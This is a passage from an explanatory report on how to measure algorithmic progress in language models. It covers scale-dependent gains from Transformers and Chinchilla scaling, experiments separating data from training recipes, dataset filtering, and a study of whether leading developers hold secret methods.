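The regression can also underestimate progress. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, it attributes too much of the improvement to data. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimate was 93% when the correlation between data and quality of methods was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. He warns that the size of the bias depends on how much he assumed developers differ.

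One piece of evidence suggests that Ho's estimate was too high. Experiments that vary the data while keeping the methods fixed put β at about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in Ho's fit. If the whole difference were selection bias, Ho's study would have overstated the rate about ninefold. The compute needed would then halve about every six years instead of every eight months, so methods would improve by only about 12% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the two studies could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributed the discrepancy to the scale of the models in its data. Ho has since called the objection potentially devastating.

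The 2025 study partly answers Whitfill's criticism, because it estimated k from families of models that share a recipe. Within a family, methods can't vary with compute. The study's regression on compute and date, the kind of analysis Whitfill criticised, gave 20-fold a year, while the family method gave 6-fold. One would expect the regression to give the higher figure if efficient developers use less compute. In logarithms, however, 20-fold is only 1.7 times as fast as 6-fold, far less than nine times. The study used only three families, so this is suggestive at most. Whitfill would prefer experiments that assign methods or compute at random, or some event that changes how much compute developers can get without affecting the quality of their methods.

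### Is there really an exponential?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, questions whether there has been a steady stream of better algorithms. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), he discusses three figures that seem to confirm one another: Ho's halving every 8 months, a guess of about 4-fold a year by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and the roughly 3-fold yearly fall in the price of running models. Byrnes argues that each figure has a different explanation and that they agree by coincidence. He admits that he has no experience training language models.

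Byrnes objects to Ho's figure because some gains grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. If the switch to Transformers in 2018 was worth ten times as much at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018, Ho's method would show an extra tenfold algorithmic improvement by 2025, or 39% a year. It would show this even if nobody invented anything after 2018 and companies just built bigger Transformers. Byrnes thinks this effect accounts for most of the measured exponential. Apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla result, he credits changes to the core learning algorithm with perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018. He accepts that faster software helps, but says it can't keep compounding, because a chip can't exceed its peak arithmetic rate.

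Byrnes finds Amodei's figure hard to believe because 4-fold a year for seven years comes to 16,000-fold, and he suspects double counting. But Amodei was guessing at the current rate, and the rate may have been lower in earlier years. Byrnes attributes most of the fall in the price of running models to distillation, in which developers use each better large model to make a better small one.

Byrnes accepts that training has become much cheaper. He cites the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months, which is close to the rate Byrnes disputes. He thinks cheaper hardware, better data and one-time improvements could together explain the drop.

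Ho accepted much of Byrnes's argument in a review for Epoch AI, published shortly after the argument first appeared. Ho notes that DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a 10-fold yearly gain would make it about a million times as efficient. The two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. He now thinks that almost all existing estimates, including his own, were misleading about where the gains came from, and that much of the progress came from better data and a few changes whose benefits grow with scale.

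He kept his guess of 10-fold a year. He pointed out that the experiments behind the scale argument were tiny and researchers extrapolated their results across five orders of magnitude of compute. Capabilities also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if the gains come mainly from making models bigger.

The 2024 data can't settle whether progress came from steady invention or from a few old inventions whose benefit grows with scale, because both explanations fit about equally well. The data include many models from after 2018 with very different amounts of compute, so the fit should in principle have shown no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size. This test is weak because compute and date rise together. Ho and his colleagues also tried versions of the formula in which the benefit of scale changes,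 including over time. These predicted the left-out models almost as well as the version they chose.

### How much of progress comes from methods

AI forecasters often multiply growth in compute by growth in efficiency and call the result growth in *effective compute*. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about 10-fold a year, based on hardware that improves 1.5-fold a year, spending that grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms. It calls this estimate conservative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about 5-fold a year and efficiency roughly 2-fold to 6-fold.

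Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add, and one can work out the share that comes from methods. If compute grows by a factor c each year and efficiency by a factor g, the share is

$$\frac{\ln g}{\ln g + \ln c}$$

If compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and methods account for ln 3 / ln 15, or about 41%, of the growth. If efficiency grows 6-fold, their share is ln 6 / ln 30, or about 53%, and at Ho's 10-fold rate it is about 59%. If Whitfill's most pessimistic reading were right, it would be about 6%. Whether compute or methods contributed more therefore depends on which yearly rate of efficiency growth is correct.

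*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also reaches a low figure, using a different approach. It attributes a factor of close to 5,000 at the frontier to compute and 7.5 to methods that developers share, which would make the shared methods' part about 19%. That figure excludes what only individual developers know.

These shares are easy to misread because the calculation treats compute and methods as independent. Suppose a developer increases compute from 1 unit to 100 and adopts a new method that multiplies effective compute by 2 at the small scale and by 20 at the large one. Effective compute rises from 1 to 2,000, and the developer ends up with the same model whichever change comes first, but the shares differ. If the developer switches methods first, the switch contributes a factor of 2 and the larger run contributes 1,000, so methods get 9% of the credit.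 If the developer scales up first, compute contributes a factor of 100 and the new method contributes 20, so methods get 39%.

Averaging over the possible orders gives 24% here. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for image classifiers, using a game theory technique called Shapley values, and credited algorithms with 25% to 70% of the improvement. The average is a fair way to divide the credit, but it doesn't predict what would happen if one input stopped growing. In the example, a developer who never got past 1 unit of compute would gain only a factor of 2 from the new method. Inventing methods also takes compute for experiments, so a freeze on compute would probably slow the invention of new methods too.

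The share of progress over time that comes from better methods does not measure the gap between two developers, because a method that helps both equally leaves that gap unchanged.

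## Whether better methods help large developers more than small ones

Researchers usually assume that a better method cuts compute needs by the same factor in large training runs as in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues, a team based mostly at MIT, tested this assumption and concluded that most of the measured progress in language models came from two changes that cut compute needs by a larger factor in larger runs.

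To allow for this, they treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute. If a model trained with the old method on compute C performs as well as one trained with the new method on C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain at that scale. If f is the same at every scale, one small experiment is enough to measure it.

### Old parts in a small Transformer

The team started with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributed. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about 100,000 times smaller than Llama 3 405B. They swapped in one older component at a time, checked several learning rates, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

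| Newer part | Older part | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block | Normalisation after each block | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding, from the 2017 Transformer | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
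| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05 |

Together, these improvements yield less than the product of their separate gains. When the researchers restored the old activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule all at once, the modern version was better by a factor of only 1.33, compared with the 3.55 predicted from the separate results. The modern Transformer's gain over an LSTM was 7.9, compared with a predicted 21.7. The researchers suggest that components from the same period work better together. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so testing car parts one at a time would exaggerate how much each had improved.

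How far the gains fall short of predictions depends on how they are measured. The 1.33 comes from curves fitted through models of several sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55. For the comparison with the LSTM, they give 5.9.

Either way, the changes they tested combine to less than a 10-fold improvement at this scale. The team then multiplied this by rough estimates from other papers: 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The total is about 76-fold, but Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the improvement over roughly the same decade was 22,000-fold. The gains at small scale leave a factor of about 290 unexplained.

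### Why the Transformer's advantage grows

An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary in a fixed-length list of numbers. At each step, learned switches called gates control how much of the summary to erase and what to add. To use a word from 100 tokens back, the network must preserve information about it through 100 updates. A Transformer keeps a record of every token in the passage, and attention lets it use the distant word's record directly.

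Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million. Both kinds learned from the same web text, cut into tokens in the same way, and the team tuned learning rates separately for each. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips. After subtracting 1.9 for the loss that no model can avoid, they fitted a power law to each kind of network:

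$$L_{\text{LSTM}} - 1.9 = 39.7\,C^{-0.067}, \qquad L_{\text{Transformer}} - 1.9 = 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

The exponents give the slopes. Ten times the compute removes about 14% of the LSTM's avoidable loss and 19% of the Transformer's. An LSTM therefore needs a larger and larger multiple of the Transformer's compute to keep up with it. One can see this by solving each equation for the compute needed to reach an avoidable loss ℓ and dividing the LSTM's figure by the Transformer's:

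$$\text{gain}(\ell) = \frac{(39.7/\ell)^{1/0.067}}{(86.2/\ell)^{1/0.093}} \;\propto\; \ell^{-4.2}$$

The gain rises as the target gets harder because the two exponents differ. If they were equal, ℓ would cancel and the gain would be the same at every target. Lowering ℓ from 3.4 to 2.5 multiplies the gain by (3.4/2.5)^4.2, or about 3.6. The measured gain rose by about the same factor, from 7.9 at the first target to 29 at the second. Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's training compute multiplies its gain over the LSTM by about 2.4.

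The benefit of the smaller refinements doesn't depend on scale in this way. A Transformer with all four old parts had an exponent of 0.089, close enough to the modern version's 0.093 that the researchers treat the refinements as equally useful at every scale they tested. Changing the optimizer also made little difference to the exponent.

### From Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's

The other change whose gain grows with scale is the switch from Kaplan's advice, which was to put most extra compute into larger models, to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without training any models. They assumed that Hoffmann's formula for the loss was correct and worked out how a developer who followed Kaplan's advice would have fared.

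With their constants, a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget they use for 2023, works out like this:

| | Kaplan's balance | Chinchilla's balance |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50 billion | 5.8 billion |
| Training tokens | 43 billion | 373 billion |
| Avoidable loss from limited model size | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Avoidable loss from limited data | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Total avoidable loss | 0.53 | 0.43 |

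A developer who follows Kaplan trains a large model on too little text. A run with Chinchilla's balance of model size and training text could reach the same loss of 0.53 with 3.7 times less compute.

The imbalance gets worse as budgets grow, because Kaplan's rule increases model size much faster than dataset size. By the same formula, the gain from switching is about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP but about 18 at 10²⁴. These figures depend heavily on the formula's constants. Ho and colleagues calculated a gain of only 2 to 4 at the scale of the largest models of early 2024, though they found that it varies with scale.

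### Rebuilding the total

For 2023 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues multiply three factors:

$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}360$$

The factors are rounded. The factor of 352 is the extrapolated gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers that still follow Kaplan's balance. The 3.7 is the gain from rebalancing, and the 2.6 covers all gains treated as independent of scale, most of which come from an assumed factor of 2 for mixture of experts. On a logarithmic scale, the first two factors make up 88% of the total, and the switch to Transformers alone makes up 72%.

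The result is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The team thinks the gap could come from better data, better tokenizers, many small improvements they didn't test, or errors in the slopes. But the 22,000 figure is itself uncertain. Ho and colleagues never saw a gain of even 10,000 between any two models in their data, and they warned that recent methods might bring little or no benefit to models much smaller than today's.

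The new total is also uncertain, because the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published with the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 gives 6,930, about twice the figure in the current version of the paper.

The team estimates that a decade of better methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain for small training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold improvement they expect from hardware over ten years under Moore's law. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar comparison with figures from the first version of the study. Methods improved 21,400-fold for a developer whose compute grew along with the frontier from 2017 to 2025, but 155-fold for one who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, so a developer who had already adopted it gained far less.

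### Progress compared with what?

When a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Suppose a company spends several years training larger and larger models with the same recipe, a Transformer with mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, compared with LSTMs, the company's methods would appear to improve by about 63% a year, or more than 11-fold over five years, because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. The same models would have a constant twofold advantage over dense Transformers, so by that comparison the rate of improvement would be zero.

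Both figures are correct. As Byrnes argued, a high rate of progress relative to 2012 doesn't mean that developers are still finding better methods, and it is weak evidence of what a newcomer, who already has the Transformer, would gain by waiting for new ones.

The benchmark-based estimates have a related weakness. Ho and colleagues (2025) use the formula S = k ln C + b and assume that better methods raise b but not k, which adds the same amount of capability at every scale. If a method instead raised k, the benefit of compute, by Δk, it would add Δk × ln C, which is larger for developers with more compute. Testing this would require models from around the same time that differ greatly in size, and the researchers left that for later work.

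### The same paper in two developers' hands

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained more from better algorithms than small ones. Suppose a developer with 100 units of compute and another with 10 both switch from LSTMs to Transformers on the day the Transformer paper appears. Based on the study's fitted curves, the larger developer's gain is about 2.4 times the smaller one's. Measured by the compute LSTMs would need to match them, the gap between the two widens from 10-fold to about 24-fold.

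If efficiency rises with compute, a developer with more compute can be more efficient than others using exactly the same methods. This is a problem for the openness view, because the advantage exists even when no method is secret. It also complicates the compute view, which assumes that published methods keep the leader and its followers about equally efficient.

But measured by loss, the smaller developer gains slightly more from the switch to Transformers. When the curves are extended to 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, the smaller developer's loss falls by 0.56 and the larger one's by 0.52, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.19 to 0.15. The larger developer saves more compute because its loss is already low, and an LSTM would need enormously more compute to lower it further. The finding that large developers gain more is therefore about compute saved, and doesn't imply that the gap in quality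 between large and small developers' models has widened. Whether it has depends on how much capability a small reduction in loss brings when the loss is already low.

The smaller developer's goal also matters. Better methods help a start-up as much as Google if both want to reproduce the same earlier model. The advantage of scale applies to developers trying to lead the frontier or stay near it, since they have to keep training larger models to benefit from that advantage.

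### Other methods

Mixture of experts may be another method that favors large developers. Gundlach's team assigned it a constant 2-fold efficiency gain, because they found it hard to test in tiny models and earlier papers reported mostly gains of that size or less. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of more than 300 trained models, found that the advantage over dense models grows as a power law with compute. A 17.5-billion-parameter model designed using this rule was more than 7 times as efficient as a dense equivalent. Forethought points to another study that found a 20-fold gain at a smaller scale, so researchers don't yet agree on the size of the effect. If the gain does grow with compute, Gundlach's team has underestimated how much past progress depended on scale.

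New optimizers seem to help small developers more than large ones. Developers have trained most language models with AdamW, although many papers claim that some other optimizer is 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The fastest ones, including Muon and Soap, use whole matrices to adjust a layer's weights, while AdamW scales each weight's update separately. They were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast for the largest. If the trend continues, a university group would benefit more from them than a frontier company would. Even the largest speedup is modest, though, and much smaller than the gains from Transformers.

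Nobody has published a curve of this kind for reasoning training, which is probably the most important method since 2023. Forethought thinks the gain from this training probably grows with scale, partly because small models trained this way stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. It calls this evidence suggestive and adds that an experiment would be hard to design, because reasoning training comes after many other choices.

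### How far to trust the extrapolation

The main weakness of Gundlach's study is that the team drew conclusions about models far larger than those they tested. Their largest Transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the 6ND rule. The 2023 budget they extrapolate to is about 65,000 times as large, and developers have since trained models with thousands of times more compute than that budget.

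A small error in the slopes makes a big difference when the curves are extended this far. When the team made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total of 3,360 ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without fixing the curve to a measured point, it ranged from 17 to over 2 million. In every case, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress.

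The fits look very good, with margins of error on the exponents of 0.001 or less. But those margins measure only how closely the points lie to the line, not whether more effort could have produced better LSTMs. Researchers needed years to work out how to scale Transformers well, and few have tried as hard with LSTMs. The team did test a two-layer LSTM, which performed worse than their one-layer version, but they concede that undiscovered settings could narrow the gap or even change the slopes.

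The experiments also used passages of only 128 tokens. Ho and colleagues note that tests on passages of more than 1,000 tokens may favor Transformers more, so the experiments could have understated the Transformer's advantage. The team ran no experiments on datasets, although better data might also change the slopes, and they considered no methods from after 2023.

Earlier studies disagree about whether architectures change the slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite work from 2017 and 2022 that found little difference between several designs, and a 2021 study of speech models in which Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs. The 2024 data from Ho and colleagues offer little support for changing slopes. Formulas with changing exponents explained 88% to 91% of the variation in held-out models, and the simple version without them explained about 91%.

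They also estimated the Transformer's gain directly and got 6.6 at 10²² FLOP and 7.2 at 10²⁵. Their formula for this estimate holds fixed the percentage by which a Transformer lowers avoidable loss at every scale, which by itself keeps the gain nearly constant. The estimate therefore can't show whether the gain grows, so it doesn't contradict the figure of 352. Even with that restriction, its 95% interval at 10²⁵ FLOP runs from 3.3 to 45.7.

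The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to grow with scale, since the experiments show this directly within the range they cover. Any exact figure for the advantage at the frontier is little more than a guess.

### When better methods have to wait for compute

Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress so far has favored large training runs, and consider what this means if compute stops growing. The usual model multiplies the quality of algorithms A by training compute T, so better algorithms always help. They contrast it with an extreme alternative:

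$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Here a better algorithm helps only until A reaches T. After that, the developer lacks the compute to use better methods, and capability stays at T² until the developer gets more compute.

Suppose again that two developers have 10 and 100 units of compute, and that both have access to every algorithm. While A is below 10, both benefit from each improvement and the gap in capability stays at 10 to 1. Once A passes 10, further improvements don't help the smaller developer, even though it has access to them, and its capability stays at 10 × 10 = 100. The larger developer keeps improving until A reaches 100, when its capability is 100 × 100 = 10,000 and the gap is 100 to 1.

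Nobody has fitted this model to data, and it is surely too harsh. The Transformer and Chinchilla's balance help less in small runs, but nothing suggests that gains from all new methods stop abruptly at some amount of compute. Cunningham and colleagues offer it to show how far the usual assumption could mislead people who expect better algorithms to make up for a shortage of chips.

They also give a reason to doubt that better methods must favor large developers. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their employers were building ever larger ones. A researcher with a fixed budget has little reason to look for a method that pays off only at 100 times that budget, and couldn't check that it worked. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. A poorer developer could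 do the same today, working on problems that the richest companies have so far given less attention. Nobody knows how large the gains would be.

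## Whether the gains came from data rather than algorithms

Estimates of algorithmic progress include gains from better training data. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks these gains are a large part of the total. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs vastly better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. To find out where the gains came from, Millidge proposed training models with old and new algorithms on both old and new data, and said he would bet on the data.

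### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutskever, and Jerry Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one open model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and one public dataset, from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. They trained a model for each of the 49 combinations of recipe and dataset.

This crossed design separates the effects of data and recipe by changing one while keeping the other the same. If GPT-2's recipe does better on Ultra-FineWeb than on OpenWebText, the difference must come from the data, and if OLMo 2's recipe beats GPT-2's on the same text, the difference must come from the recipe. Comparing the actual models of 2019 and 2025 can't separate these effects, since their developers changed both the data and the recipe.

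Patel and Han compared datasets using scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests, because some datasets are easier to predict than others, which makes their losses not comparable. They trained models with five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and looked for the best balance of model size and data at each. They then calculated compute-equivalent gains from the curves of score against compute.

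At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data brought a 12.0-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han describe the two as mostly independent, because the sum of a recipe effect and a dataset effect accounts for 88% of the variation in scores.

In terms of compute, though, the gains overlap a lot. Changing the recipe and the data together brought a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains (12.0 × 3.7) would give 44-fold. If all three figures start from the 2019 recipe and dataset, a developer who already had the 2025 data gained only about 1.25-fold from the newer recipe, while one who already had the 2025 recipe gained about 4-fold from the newer data. Newer data gives the larger gain in either order, but the size of each gain depends on what the developer already has.

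### What makes one dataset better than another

OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs only about 5.8 billion tokens, so OpenWebText was big enough. The newer datasets' advantage must have come mainly from their quality. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a general shift from approving good sources in advance to filtering and scoring large web crawls.

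*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports 416 experiments that kept the training recipe fixed and varied only the data, using text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its main score combines 22 tests, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect answers.

*Extraction* pulls the readable text out of a web page's code. Replacing Common Crawl's ready-made text with a better extraction raised the score from 20.7 to 24.1 for models with 1.4 billion parameters. *Deduplication* removes copies and near-copies, so the model spends less of its training memorising the same passages. Two quite different deduplication methods gave nearly identical results.

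*Filtering* selects which of the remaining pages to keep. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on about 400,000 documents, half good examples and half random web pages. It learned which words and short phrases distinguish the two, then scored every page, and the researchers kept the top 10%. This worked better than six other approaches, including asking a language model whether each page was helpful.

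The choice of good examples mattered a great deal. The best set combined instructions and answers written for chatbots with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 with this set, against 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia. Human judgments of quality were of little use for picking training text.

Filtering of this kind also takes little computing power. *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a similar classifier can score 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 ordinary processors and no GPU. Using a language model as the judge would take about 6,000 hours of H100 time. To check whether a dataset helps, the researchers take a model that is almost fully trained, add the candidate text to its last 10 billion training tokens, and measure how much it improves.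 This takes about 110 GPU hours, compared with 1,200 for training a small model from scratch.

Developers can also have models write *synthetic text*, such as worked solutions or textbook-style explanations that are rare on the web. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats synthetic text, together with distillation, as the strongest reason to think data explains much of the measured progress. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, though that figure excludes the compute already used to train the original. Patel and Han did not test synthetic text as a way of enlarging a dataset, so their 12-fold gain is little evidence of what it can add.

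Cleaner text should save compute because a model learns less from a garbled token than from a good one. Subramanyam and Chen (2025) tested this in *Scaling Laws Revisited* by corrupting training text to different degrees. They added a term for data quality to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and found that loss changed predictably with quality. A model trained on better text could therefore be smaller and still reach the same loss. However, random corruption is only a crude approximation of spam and bad writing.

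### Twelve-fold or three-fold

Gundlach and colleagues give data a smaller role. They read Li and colleagues' *DataComp-LM* as showing that most historical web datasets differ in compute efficiency by at most about 3-fold, for training runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. They also read it as claiming a 10-fold gain for its new dataset.

These figures conflict less than they seem to. In the tests by Li and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter models trained on four well-known older datasets scored between 34.2 and 36.9, and one trained on the newly filtered dataset scored 41.0. So progress in public data seems to have been slow until researchers found good classifiers. Patel and Han's comparison ends after that jump. Gundlach and colleagues accept that newer datasets such as Ultra-FineWeb could have a larger effect.

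The larger claims for new datasets also need care. Li and colleagues report that their best model came close to Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less compute. But Meta trained that model on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, far more than makes efficient use of training compute. Part of the 6.6-fold saving therefore reflects Meta's choice to train a small model for a very long time. In a fairer comparison using the same recipe, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens of the new dataset scored 44.1, while one trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, another filtered dataset, scored 41.9. This suggests at least a twofold gain in compute efficiency over a strong competitor.

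The tests may matter more than anything else. Wang and colleagues trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a large web dataset, and on Ultra-FineWeb, their filtered version of it:

| Test | FineWeb | Ultra-FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25.2 | 35.7 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 59.2 | 70.6 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 28.8 | 32.2 |
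| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3 | 73.7 |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 55.6 | 55.8 |

Nearly all of the improvement is on exam questions, probably because the classifier's good examples included textbooks and synthetic educational text. It therefore selects pages that resemble study material, and OLMES consists of exam questions like these. A filter that happens to match the test can produce a large compute-equivalent gain without making the model much better at anything else.

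In Patel and Han's results, The Pile, a dataset with 22 sources that include patents, legal opinions and program code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. They think its contents weren't much help with everyday English questions, and that they would have seen very different gains on tests of programming.

The experiment's training runs were also tiny. Llama 3 405B took 3.8 million times as much compute as the largest of them. At that size, the Transformer refinements that keep training stable become more valuable, and Patel and Han think better recipes have mainly helped by making very large runs possible. Their comparison doesn't count that benefit. It also leaves out better tokenizers and designs that make models cheaper to run.

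The gains from better data could shrink as models get larger, because a large model may be able to absorb low-quality text that would take up capacity a small model needs. Strict filtering also leaves less text to train on. Ultra-FineWeb has about a trillion English tokens, so training on 15 trillion would mean going through it about 15 times. Patel and Han expect that to work worse than training on a larger dataset of lower average quality.

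There is some evidence that dataset rankings carry over to larger models. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of building a dataset and found a correlation of 0.84 between the results for models of 400 million and 7 billion parameters. But Wang and colleagues note that FineWeb-Edu beat plain FineWeb on HellaSwag after 8 billion training tokens, then did worse than FineWeb on HellaSwag and other tests after 380 billion.

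Better data probably did more than better recipes for small pretraining runs scored on school-style questions. It may well have done more in general, but the ratio at the frontier may not be 12 to 3.7. We also can't assume that better data explains the part of algorithmic progress that Gundlach and colleagues left unexplained, because they measured loss on a fixed text. One of them, commenting on Millidge's argument, said they don't claim that data makes up the remainder.

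### Does fast catch-up point to data?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel had already drawn a bolder conclusion from the short lag of open models: data is the real driver of progress. He reasons that a follower can extract data from a leader's model by sending it questions through its public interface and saving the answers, but can't extract its training tricks and settings that way. If those tricks drove most of the progress, catching up would be harder than it is.

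One problem is that a model's answers benefit from everything that went into it. If a leader got ahead entirely through a secret optimizer, its model would still give better answers, and a follower could train on them. The follower would then catch up through data, even though the original advance came from an algorithm.

Training tricks also spread in other ways, such as through published papers and researchers who remember them when they change jobs. *Model Maker Moats* argues that data is a stronger barrier than algorithms because no single person can leak the trillions of tokens used to train a model. If papers and staff movement explain most of the catching up, a short lag is what one would expect in a field driven by algorithms.

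Data can also leak unintentionally. From the New World's *Why You're Wrong About AI Data* points out that people post chatbots' answers online, where they become part of the next public dataset. This supports Patel's case, because followers get some of the leader's data even if they never query its model.

But his experiment with Han doesn't test the argument, because the datasets they compared came largely from public web pages, and anyone could have improved them without access to a leading model. To test it, researchers would need to compare followers who train on a leader's answers with similar followers who don't. Without that comparison, fast catch-up shows that leaders' advantages don't last long, but not whether they came from data or algorithms.

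### Open datasets and expensive ones

If the gains came mainly from data, a newcomer benefits more from an open dataset than from an open architecture. By Patel and Han's figures, someone with GPT-2's recipe and the 2025 data would be well ahead of someone with OLMo 2's recipe and the 2019 data. Li and colleagues complain that the documentation for Llama, Mistral and Gemma describes the training data only coarsely, if at all, which is a more serious problem if data matters this much.

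Newcomers are still in a fairly good position with filtered web text. Ultra-FineWeb and the dataset from *DataComp-LM* are free to download, and the smallest experiments in *DataComp-LM* take 26 hours on one H100. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, would call this kind of progress algorithmic. In remarks quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat*, he says that people can study the step from OpenWebText to FineWeb with some GPUs and don't need human experts to produce data for it. If a better filter is counted this way, as one more published method, the finding supports the openness view.

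But filtering can only select from what is already on the web. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes the quality of data from its coverage, meaning whether the data shows a skill at all. The web has plenty of finished financial models, for example, but few records of someone building one step by step. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to produce such demonstrations. MBI Deep Dives' *The Salience of Data* adds that most useful data is in private collections, so developers have to license it or build their own collections, as Anthropic did by scanning books.

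If the gains came from data, copyright rules and the price of expert labor would affect newcomers much more than access to papers. Patel writes that teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and explain their reasoning. Such a dataset costs small and large companies roughly the same, but large ones can spread the cost over many more users. Compute is still the bigger expense. Millidge puts the annual revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two of the main data suppliers, at around $1 billion each from all their customers. Anthropic alone spent about twice their combined revenue on compute for research and training in 2025.

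Greenblatt doubts that expert-made data has contributed much, while Patel thinks models need enormous amounts of it for every field. If Greenblatt is right, newcomers can get most of the benefit from public web text and good filters. Patel and Han's experiment can't settle the disagreement, because it covers only pretraining, and much of the data that developers buy from experts goes into post-training.

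## Whether leading developers have methods that others lack

A better dataset or algorithm gives a developer a lead only until its rivals have it too. According to the openness view, this never takes long, but Aschenbrenner thought the leaders' secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times a rival's compute. Outsiders can't inspect a secret method, but they can look for its effects, because a company with a better method should get better models than its rivals from the same amount of compute.

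### Comparing 809 models

Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT looked for such effects in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (February 2026). They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them open-weight models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They estimated each model's training compute with the 6ND rule and took its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, after correcting for lucky guesses. They then converted each score y into log-odds and fitted

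$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C + \delta_{\text{period}} + \nu_{\text{developer}} + \varepsilon$$

The coefficient β_c is the benefit of ten times more compute. The researchers estimate it at 0.789, which would raise a model's score from 30% to about 49%. The period effect δ is how much developers in general improved after the first year of the data. The developer effect ν, which the researchers call secret sauce, is how much better a company's models do than those of small developers with the same compute in the same period. The residual ε is whatever remains particular to one model.

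Including a developer effect partly answers Whitfill's objection to earlier studies. It keeps lasting differences between companies' methods from distorting the estimated benefit of compute, but a company whose methods improve as its budget grows can still distort the estimate.

To express an effect as compute, one asks how much extra compute would raise the log-odds by the same amount:

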